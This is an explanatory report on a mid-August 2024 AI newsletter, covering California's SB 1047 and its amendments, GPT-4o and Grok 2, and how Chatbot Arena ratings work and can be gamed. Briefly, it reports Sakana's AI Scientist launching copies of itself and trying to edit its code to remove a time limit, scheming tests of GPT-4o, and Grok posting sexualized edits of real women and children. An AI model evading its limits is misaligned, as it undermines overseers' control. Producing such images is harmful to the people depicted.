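# Model Updates and the SB 1047 Amendments, Mid-August 2024

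## The newsletter, the week and the bill before it was amended

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, was a California bill to prevent catastrophes that very capable AI systems might cause. It would have required companies that train the largest and most expensive models to plan, test and certify their safety precautions. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In mid-August, the State Assembly's Appropriations Committee changed several of its central provisions. That same week, there was news of a revised GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 2.

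### Mowshowitz's newsletter

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, which he publishes on Substack and copies to the discussion forum LessWrong. *AI #77* (2024), subtitled "A Few Upgrades", covers this week in 26 sections, from everyday uses of chatbots to jokes at the end. In a typical section, he quotes social media posts, a company announcement or a news story and comments on each, often in a line or two. He mixes news and opinion, so readers have to separate them.

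The LessWrong copy opens with an apology for late posting, so its date doesn't reliably show when Mowshowitz wrote the issue. He knew that the Appropriations Committee had amended SB 1047, which it did on 15 August, but wrote that the full details were not yet out. LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, dates the amended text 19 August in its *Bill Texts* (2024). The most likely date for the issue is 15 August, because that was a Thursday, the usual day for the series. He wrote one part before the amendments and kept it in, with a label, "for posterity", so some of his remarks concern a version of the bill that the committee had just replaced.

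Mowshowitz openly supported the bill. In *AI #77* he called it a good bill, expected it to have little or no effect on innovation, and thought its economic effect would be positive even for someone who didn't care about catastrophic risk. In his later *Guide to SB 1047* he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" and wrote that opponents who said compliance was impossible were "basically lying".

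This matters less for what he wrote about the bill's contents, which is easy to check against the legislature's own documents and mostly holds up. His account of opponents' motives is weaker. For example, he may be right that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies hurried to collect objections before the amendments made them obsolete, but his only evidence was the timing.

### The field in August 2024

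Seventeen months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, several companies had models about as good, but none had a clear successor. Mowshowitz sorted models into rough levels based on OpenAI's version numbers, and put Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all at level 4, with none above about 4.2. He thought too little time had passed for the lack of a level 5 model to be very worrying, but he was troubled that so many companies had reached the same level and stopped. That suggested a plateau that would last until someone found a better algorithm. He allowed that the companies might instead be supplying the faster and cheaper models that customers wanted. The investor Paul Graham passed on a friend's estimate that the price of AI for a given performance had fallen about a hundredfold in each of the past two years. The journalist Timothy Lee thought the past year's fall was far smaller, and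 found the best models only marginally better than GPT-4.

In the week's smaller news, companies continued to build products around models of roughly equal strength. Google announced the Pixel 9, the first phone with its full set of new AI features, and launched Gemini Live, an assistant that holds spoken conversations. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a paper on an "AI Scientist", a system for automating research from start to finish. In some runs, the system launched copies of itself and tried to edit its own code to remove a time limit. OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board and presented him as an expert in AI safety, but the safety researcher Zack Stein-Perlman could not find any statement by Kolter on extreme risks.

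### The bill's path to August

SB 1047 had moved easily through the legislature up to this point, with only two votes against it in five months of roll calls. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting. In the Assembly, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June and the Judiciary Committee 9 to 1 on 2 July. It then went to Appropriations, which reviews what bills will cost the state, for a hearing on 7 August. The serious opposition came from outside the legislature, from technology companies and investors, and later from members of Congress.

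Legislators had amended the bill eight times by 3 July, and that day's version was still current on 14 August. The fullest explanation of the bill from this period is slightly older than that version. It is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the 18 June hearing that includes the committee's proposed amendments. The transcript published by CalMatters shows that Wiener accepted those amendments at the hearing. But he had also agreed to rework the enforcement provisions with the Judiciary Committee, so the June terms on enforcement were provisional.

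Mowshowitz's list of what the August amendments removed or limited partly confirms how much of the June version lasted. It includes the "reasonable assurance" standard, the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalties, the rules on uniform pricing, and civil penalties without harm, so all of these must still have been in the bill on 14 August. The list doesn't confirm finer details, such as deadlines and percentages.

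The privacy committee was not neutral either, since it had rewritten parts of the bill. It called the requirements "not onerous" and the bare minimum that Californians should expect.

### Which models and which harms

A new model counted as a *covered model* if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer was to reasonably assess the cost using average cloud computing prices at the start of training. The privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the threshold computing power, so the bill probably would not have covered any model then on the market.

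From 2027 a state office could change the computing threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. Mowshowitz considered this the most important thing to know about the bill, because a survey he cited found that only 24% of respondents were confident that it would not affect older models. He was right about the cost threshold, but he described the office's power over the computing threshold as a power to raise it, and the June version also let the office lower it. The committee wanted this power partly in case models trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous. Even then, the bill would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million. The committee also saw that if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could fall below the cost threshold, and it would take a new law to bring it back under the bill.

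The bill treated anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. Fine-tuning at the threshold would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million.

The privacy committee doubted that an original developer could carry this responsibility. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is 65 million times the second. A developer would therefore have been responsible for its model's safety after almost any change an outsider could afford to make. The difficulty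 is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The committee's only remedy was to let the state office revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

The bill defined *critical harm* as any of the following, where a covered model or a modified copy of one caused or enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
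- losses on the same scale from a model acting autonomously, in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that was already publicly accessible. An earlier version had a wider exception, for any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee objected that this exception might cover a robot's stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee was not satisfied with its own replacement either, because the public information might have come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

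### What developers had to do

Most of the work came before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a *safety and security protocol*, the plan at the centre of the bill. In the June version the protocol had to:

- provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or a modified copy, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
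- name the tests, and the results, that would be enough to support that assurance;
- explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, and with the chance that someone might use the model to create another dangerous model;
- describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it;
- state the developer's obligations objectively enough for an outsider to judge whether it had met them;
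- set out when the developer would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol.

The bill let the developer choose its own tests, but required it to commit in writing to a standard that others could hold it to, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the plan every year.

"Reasonable assurance" became the most disputed phrase in the bill. The June text's only definition was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The assurance required was only that a model posed no *unreasonable* risk, so developers did not have to prove a model safe. It is harder to say how confident they had to be. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the standard as probably stricter than the "reasonable care" of ordinary negligence law, with far less precedent behind it. A company's lawyers could fairly complain that they did not know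 where a court would draw the line.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. From 2028, the developer also needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. No developer could release a covered model, or use it commercially, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Earlier drafts had let a developer avoid most of these duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the privacy committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed it. As a result, every covered model now fell under the full set of duties. The committee also narrowed the shutdown requirement to models and copies under the developer's control, which addressed a long-standing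 fear among open-weight developers that they would have to build a kill switch into everything they released.

### Oversight and enforcement

The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Government Operations Agency, overseen by a five-member board with one member each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and two chosen by legislative leaders. Developers would have had to send the Division their protocols and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. The Division would have issued guidance, accredited auditors, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged fees to cover its costs. The privacy committee said it put a board in charge because the Division, which also had power over the computing thresholds, would have influenced both who fell under the law and what compliance meant.

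Developers also had to certify their compliance to the Division within 30 days of a model's first release and every year thereafter. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification, estimate what critical harms the model might cause, and explain how he or she had verified compliance. These statements were made under penalty of perjury, a crime that in California covers knowing falsehoods but not honest mistakes. The clause still put a named executive at personal risk, which critics emphasized.

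Other provisions protected employees who reported violations, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The Attorney General would enforce the law and could sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. According to the privacy committee, strong remedies, including injunctions, damages and a court-ordered shutdown or deletion of a model, were limited to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee listed civil penalties separately, at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in such costs, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

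The committee's summary is not entirely clear about whether the limit also applied to the penalties. It probably did not, because the August amendments restricted civil penalties in cases without harm or imminent risk, a change that would have had little point if the bill already ruled out such penalties. If so, the state could have fined a company for a missing or inadequate protocol before its model had hurt anyone.

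## The new GPT-4o, Grok 2 and how they were measured

### Two new versions of GPT-4o

In early August 2024 OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o. On 6 August it gave developers gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a fixed version that can keep its answers to a format the developer specifies. At about the same time it put a different version into ChatGPT without announcing it. On 12 August OpenAI posted that ChatGPT had had a new model "since last week", and then offered that model to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest, which it would keep updating to match the version in ChatGPT. According to the technology site Neowin (2024), OpenAI still recommended gpt-4o-2024-08-06 for most developers.

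OpenAI would not specify how ChatGPT's new answers differed from the old ones. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the release notes, in which OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the new version and that it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes. The company did state that the model could write answers of up to 16,384 tokens, roughly four times the old maximum, and that its knowledge still ended in October 2023.

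One user quoted in *AI #77* complained that people always claim ChatGPT has changed when it hasn't, and that unannounced updates would make those arguments endless. There is now good evidence that people do judge unchanged models more harshly over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17%, and for the same pair it rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters, identified by network address.

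### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Those votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard then run by the research group LMSYS. The leaderboard also supplied most of the evidence that the new GPT-4o was better. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the leaderboard asks for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

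The Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking players. Each AI model gets a single number for its strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. The software finds the numbers that make the recorded votes most likely. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the Arena can compare two models that were never paired.

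The basic method only recognizes wins and losses, so the Arena counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The paper also explains that the scores have four digits because the Arena fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and places the others relative to it, since only the differences between scores matter.

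On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of their contests, with a tie as half a win:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported that the ChatGPT update scored 1314 from over 11,000 votes, 17 points ahead of an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. By the rating formula, a 17-point lead means OpenAI's model would win 1 / (1 + 0.907), or about 52.4%, of its contests with Google's. Against Mixtral, 200 points below, it would win about 76%.

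Chance alone probably does not explain GPT-4o's 17-point lead over Gemini, though few users would have noticed a gap that small. If the 11,000 votes were independent and the contests close to even, the margin of error on GPT-4o's score would be about 6 or 7 points either way. Gemini's rating also had a margin of error.

### Gamed and saturated

Mowshowitz thought the update looked like an improvement, but he did not see the excitement he would have expected from such scores. He had stopped giving much weight to the order at the top of the Arena, which he considered "some combination of gamed and saturated". He still found the leaderboard useful for roughly comparing models.

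On 28 August, LMSYS (2024) itself published evidence that partly supported him. It adjusted the ratings for the length and formatting of answers, to separate style from substance. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Voters had been rewarding presentation as well as content. A company could therefore raise its models' ratings without cheating, by training them on what people like.

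The more serious accusation came the next year, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before releasing Llama 4. A measured score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To see how much this mattered, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

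LMArena, which now ran the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies had margins of error of around 20 points, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

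LMArena is right about the noise, but a company that may submit several times and keep the best score can exploit it. Even 11 points would be a large part of a 17-point lead. The identical copies were also 17 points apart, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o's lead was luck, because their margins of error were about three times as wide as the rough one above.

It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to August 2024. OpenAI had tested its update on the Arena as "anonymous-chatbot", and xAI had tested Grok 2 under a code name, so anonymous testing was already normal. But Singh and colleagues counted private versions only from January to March 2025, so their count doesn't show whether either company had picked the best of several versions in summer 2024.

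They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which could help them train models to do well on it. In their experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, though that is no reason to reject the experiments.

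Even without gaming, first place could depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes in an Arena dataset, about three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the leader.

The evidence for saturation is weaker. If voters had been losing the ability to tell models apart, the stronger model in a fixed pair should have won a falling share of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues found no such trend in 2024. They also calculated that a typical model on the Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of about 220 points. The Arena could easily detect a year of progress but was much less reliable for separating first place from second. Mowshowitz thought roughly the same.

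### Grok 2

xAI announced Grok 2 and a smaller version, Grok-2 mini, on 13 August. These are the main results from xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), leaving out two older rivals, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus:

| Test | Grok-1.5 | Grok-2 mini | Grok-2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.9% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 46.2% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59.6% |
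| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.3% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 85.9% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 51.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.6% | 73.0% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.1% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 53.6% | 63.2% | 66.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
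| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 52.8% | 68.1% | 69.0% | 63.9% | – | 63.8% | 67.7% |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 85.6% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

Grok 2 was far better than Grok-1.5 and close to the best models on most of the tests, but it came first only on MathVista. xAI also claimed state-of-the-art results on DocVQA, though its own table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead. Mowshowitz wrote that he did not entirely trust xAI but did trust the numbers. His conclusion that a small team with a lot of computing power could now build a solid GPT-4-level model seems fair.

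The Arena result was consistent with this. xAI had entered an early version of Grok-2 as "sus-column-r", and Beebom's *Elon Musk's Grok-2 Beta Launched; Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* put it third, with around 12,000 votes. Ramirez-Camara, writing for Data Phoenix, adds that it tied for third with the May version of GPT-4o and came second in coding and mathematics.

Grok 2 could draw on posts on X, formerly Twitter, as they appeared, an advantage that no test in the table measured. Mowshowitz expected this to make it the best choice for many practical purposes if the model was otherwise good enough. The same access worried people who expected Grok 2 to repeat false claims circulating on X.

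### Pictures with few limits

Grok's image generator, FLUX.1 from the German company Black Forest Labs, got more attention than the language model. xAI offered it to paying X users, and it accepted many requests that other companies' services would block. Reporters at The Verge obtained pictures of politicians in violent scenes, a sexualized picture of Taylor Swift and misuses of Mickey Mouse. They reported only one refusal, for an image of a naked woman. Some users called for immediate oversight, and the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted disinformation. X soon tightened the limits on violent and sexual images, according to one of the users who had complained.

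Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, was not alarmed. In a post quoted in *AI #77*, he argued that it is very hard to hurt someone with an image of a gun, and that companies block such images to protect their brands. Mowshowitz also didn't see it as "that big a deal".

Later events support Yudkowsky on pictures of guns, but not the broader view that limits on images hardly matter. xAI replaced Flux with its own image model in December 2024, and in August 2025 it added a "spicy" setting for sexual content to its new image and video tool. From late December 2025, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress or sexualize them, and Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European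 Commission opened investigations, and X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These images hurt the people in them whether or not anyone believed they were real, a kind of harm that Yudkowsky's example left out.

### The GPT-4o system card

A system card is a developer's account of a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared on 8 August, 87 days after the company released the model on 13 May. OpenAI rated GPT-4o in four areas under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy for catastrophic risks:

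- **Cybersecurity: low.** With ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.
- **Biological threats: low.** OpenAI compared experts and novices who had only the internet with others who had help from GPT-4o, and judged that the model fell short of its threshold for medium risk.
- **Persuasion: borderline medium.** AI-written articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve cases. The voice version scored low.
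- **Autonomy: low.** GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, though it completed some of the steps.

GPT-4o was rated medium risk overall because the overall rating was set by the highest of the four ratings. OpenAI allowed itself to release only models rated medium or lower.

Mowshowitz noticed that, despite the model's low rating, people with GPT-4o did visibly better on the biological questions, and he called this "not a negative result". Zack Stein-Perlman made the same point in a forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*. Both thought parts of OpenAI's chart didn't make sense, since novices sometimes did as well as experts or better.

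Two outside groups also tested GPT-4o. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave it 86 long tasks and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested whether it could scheme, meaning game its overseers in pursuit of a goal, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

OpenAI brought in both groups only after releasing the text version. Mowshowitz objected that if such evaluations are part of deciding whether a model is safe to release, a company cannot release it first and run them afterwards. David Manheim, another critic, asked whether OpenAI had done any of the testing before the release. OpenAI says it had, and that its own Preparedness tests included a final round before launch. Outside specialists continued testing until late June, but the last phase concerned the voice mode, which came out later than the text version.

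The objection is right about METR and Apollo, but wrong if it means that OpenAI released GPT-4o untested. Still, outsiders could not check the company's tests for almost three months, and no law then set a deadline for publishing them. Mowshowitz went further and took OpenAI's mention of its voluntary commitments to the White House as an apparent admission that it had broken them. OpenAI had written only that it was publishing the card in line with those commitments.

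### When prompt caching pays

Anthropic's main news that week was prompt caching, which stores a long text after the first request so that later requests can reuse it. Developers often send a model the same text many times, such as a book that a user is asking questions about, and normally pay full price each time. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), caching could cut costs by up to 90% and waiting time by up to 85%.

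Mowshowitz calculated that caching would save money if a user even sometimes asked a second question. At launch, storing a text cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use cost 0.1 times the normal price. Two requests would therefore cost 1.35 times the price of a single uncached request, instead of 2 times, a saving of about a third. For a 100,000-token book on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that is 40.5 cents instead of 60.

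If *p* is the chance of a second question, caching is worthwhile when 1.25 + 0.1*p* is less than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 0.25/0.9, or about 28%. Mowshowitz was right if "sometimes" means more than about 28% of the time.

Anthropic kept cached text for only five minutes after its last use, so an application that sent prompts less often than that would lose money, as Simon Willison (2024) warned in *Prompt caching with Claude*. Caching did not change the price of the model's answers. In Anthropic's own example of a ten-turn conversation, the total saving was 53%.

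### Levelling off, and inventing new things

Mowshowitz guessed only that standard methods might level off near GPT-4. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much stronger claim that week. He wrote that language models cannot solve problems they have not been trained on, cannot acquire new skills without a lot of human help and "can not invent new things". He added that just making them larger would not change this, but he had little doubt that other AI systems would one day do all of these things.

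LeCun was promoting a study that attributed the apparently new abilities of large models to their memory, their knowledge of language and their use of examples in the prompt. Mowshowitz objected that the study had tested old models, including GPT-2 from 2019, so its results could not show much about the best models of 2024, let alone later ones.

Mowshowitz had expected any plateau to last only until someone found a better algorithm. That happened about four weeks later, on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and o1 solved 74%.

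The scores of August 2024 now look low. Epoch AI's *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)* lists a later version of Grok 2 at 130 on the research organization's index, which combines many tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same score, and the best model has 173. On the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, that version of Grok 2 scores 54% and the best model scores 97%.

This doesn't quite refute the guess, because much of the progress came from the kind of innovation Mowshowitz had allowed for. Standard methods still improved models, but they were no longer the fastest way to do so. The nearest thing to a direct test was GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the new reasoning training, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was clearly better than GPT-4o but well behind smaller reasoning models in mathematics.

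LeCun's claim has held up much worse. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It made no reported progress on most of them, but LeCun had said that such models could not do this at all. Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, has a rigorous mathematical definition. That settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Five outside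 experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

A proof that nobody had found before is new by any ordinary standard, even if it only recombines ideas from the training data, since human mathematicians also build on what they have read. LeCun's narrower point, that merely scaling up language models would not be enough, is easier to defend because the reasoning models also needed a new way of training.

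## What the 15 August amendments changed

### The suspense file

SB 1047 passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee through the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee decides in one sitting. A bill goes on the list if it would cost $150,000 or more in any year, or if its main purpose is to create something like a task force or commission, according to Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*. Nobody testifies at the sitting, and members rarely discuss the bills. The chair and house leaders have usually decided beforehand, after hearing from staff, bill authors and interest groups. A bill that the committee "holds" dies without a vote.

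The Senate has a similar list, and in summer 2024 the two committees stopped about a third of the 830 bills on their lists, according to CalMatters (2025). Corey Jackson, a Democratic Assembly member, called the process undemocratic and corrupt. Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate's committee, called it "an inexact process" in CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024).

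The Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its list on 7 August. On 15 August the chair, Buffy Wicks, read out decisions on 315 bills and gave this one two sentences. Wicks announced amendments "to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). Wicks didn't mention the new legal standard, the limits on penalties or the end of the Frontier Model Division. The vote was 11 to 3, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The three votes against the bill were more than it had received in all its earlier roll calls combined.

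The amended text came out on 19 August. Until then, the best guide was Nathan Calvin's list, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, but his list mostly matches the amended text. The comparisons below use the 3 July version, in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The final version also includes some changes from 22 August.

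### What Anthropic had proposed

Many of the amendments followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to Wicks on 23 July, offering to support the bill if the committee changed it. Anthropic agreed that large developers should have a safety plan, that the public should know how it works, and that companies should have a reason to make it effective. It objected to *pre-harm enforcement*, in which the state would judge whether a plan was good enough and sue before any harm had occurred.

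Its main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state office with no experience building such models might require the wrong precautions and keep requiring them.

Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on liability after a catastrophe instead. A company would write and publish its own safety and security protocol, and the state would not dictate the contents. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that a court wouldn't blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

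The proposal would let companies learn as they went, but it relies heavily on their fear of being sued. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting companies sceptical of catastrophic risk ignore it "at their own peril". The public would share that peril, and a company can't pay more in damages than it has. The proposal still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred, against companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

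### Reasonable care

The July version of the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics objected that nobody knew how much confidence that required. The amended bill instead required protections that satisfied a duty to take *reasonable care* to avoid producing such a model, so a court would look at how the developer had behaved. A developer that took sensible precautions but missed a danger nobody could have foreseen would probably have met the new standard, but it was less clear that it would have met the old one.

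The bill also listed factors a court should consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The July version had left similar factors to model jury instructions, which the Frontier Model Division would draft. The comparison with other developers could push a less careful developer to catch up, but it would do little if the whole industry was careless.

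The earlier bill required developers to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would be enough. Anthropic called this impractical because training can take months. The amended bill instead required developers to describe a testing procedure before training, and to record the actual tests and results before release in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The amendments broadened one rule, a change that Calvin's list doesn't mention. The July version prohibited commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the amended version prohibited any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company that used such a model only internally, for example to write its own software, would therefore have broken the amended rule.

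### Penalties, injunctions and perjury

The amendments swapped the conditions for fines and injunctions. Under the July version, the Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, but a court could issue an injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. After the amendments, the Attorney General could seek a fine for breaking safety duties only if there was harm or an imminent risk, while a court could issue an injunction without either. The maximum fines stayed at 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

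Calvin described the change to injunctions as a simplification. He expected injunctions to remain hard to obtain, because California courts grant them only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also removed shutdown and deletion of a model from the bill's list of remedies, though a court could still order any other relief it thought appropriate.

A violation could lead to a fine if it caused any bodily injury or property damage, a much lower threshold than a critical harm. Zvi Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote in his guide to the bill that fines required a critical harm. The bill also kept some fines that required no harm, for auditors, for operators of computing clusters and for certain violations of employees' rights.

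The amendments removed perjury from the bill. A senior executive still had to sign a yearly account of the company's compliance, but it became an ordinary statement to the Attorney General. Lying in it could still be illegal because, as Calvin noted, California already had laws on giving false documents to public agencies.

### The regulator and the price lists

The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which opponents had feared would be expensive and unpredictable. Anthropic had called its mandate "broad yet vague". The existing Government Operations Agency would instead update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and make rules for auditors. The amendments dropped other duties, including charging fees, publishing anonymized incident reports and advising the governor on AI emergencies.

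The amendments kept the board that would have supervised the Division, expanded it from five members to nine, and required it to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The new members would have included experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This would have made it hard to fill the industry seat from a leading AI company, since employees there usually own shares.

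The committee also dropped a rule requiring developers and operators of computing clusters to publish uniform price lists, so companies could keep negotiating prices with individual customers. Startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences, and Anthropic pointed out that pricing had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes.

### Fine-tuning and other people's misuse

The July version treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a developer, regardless of cost. As computing became cheaper, the rule would have covered smaller and smaller companies. The amended version added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and no agency could change that figure.

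This change made no immediate difference because that much fine-tuning cost roughly $30 million. It would start to matter once prices fell by two-thirds, or if the agency lowered the number of operations.

The amendments also narrowed the original developer's responsibility. The July definition of critical harm covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model or a modified copy. The August definition changed this to "caused or materially enabled", and counted a harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

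### What became stricter

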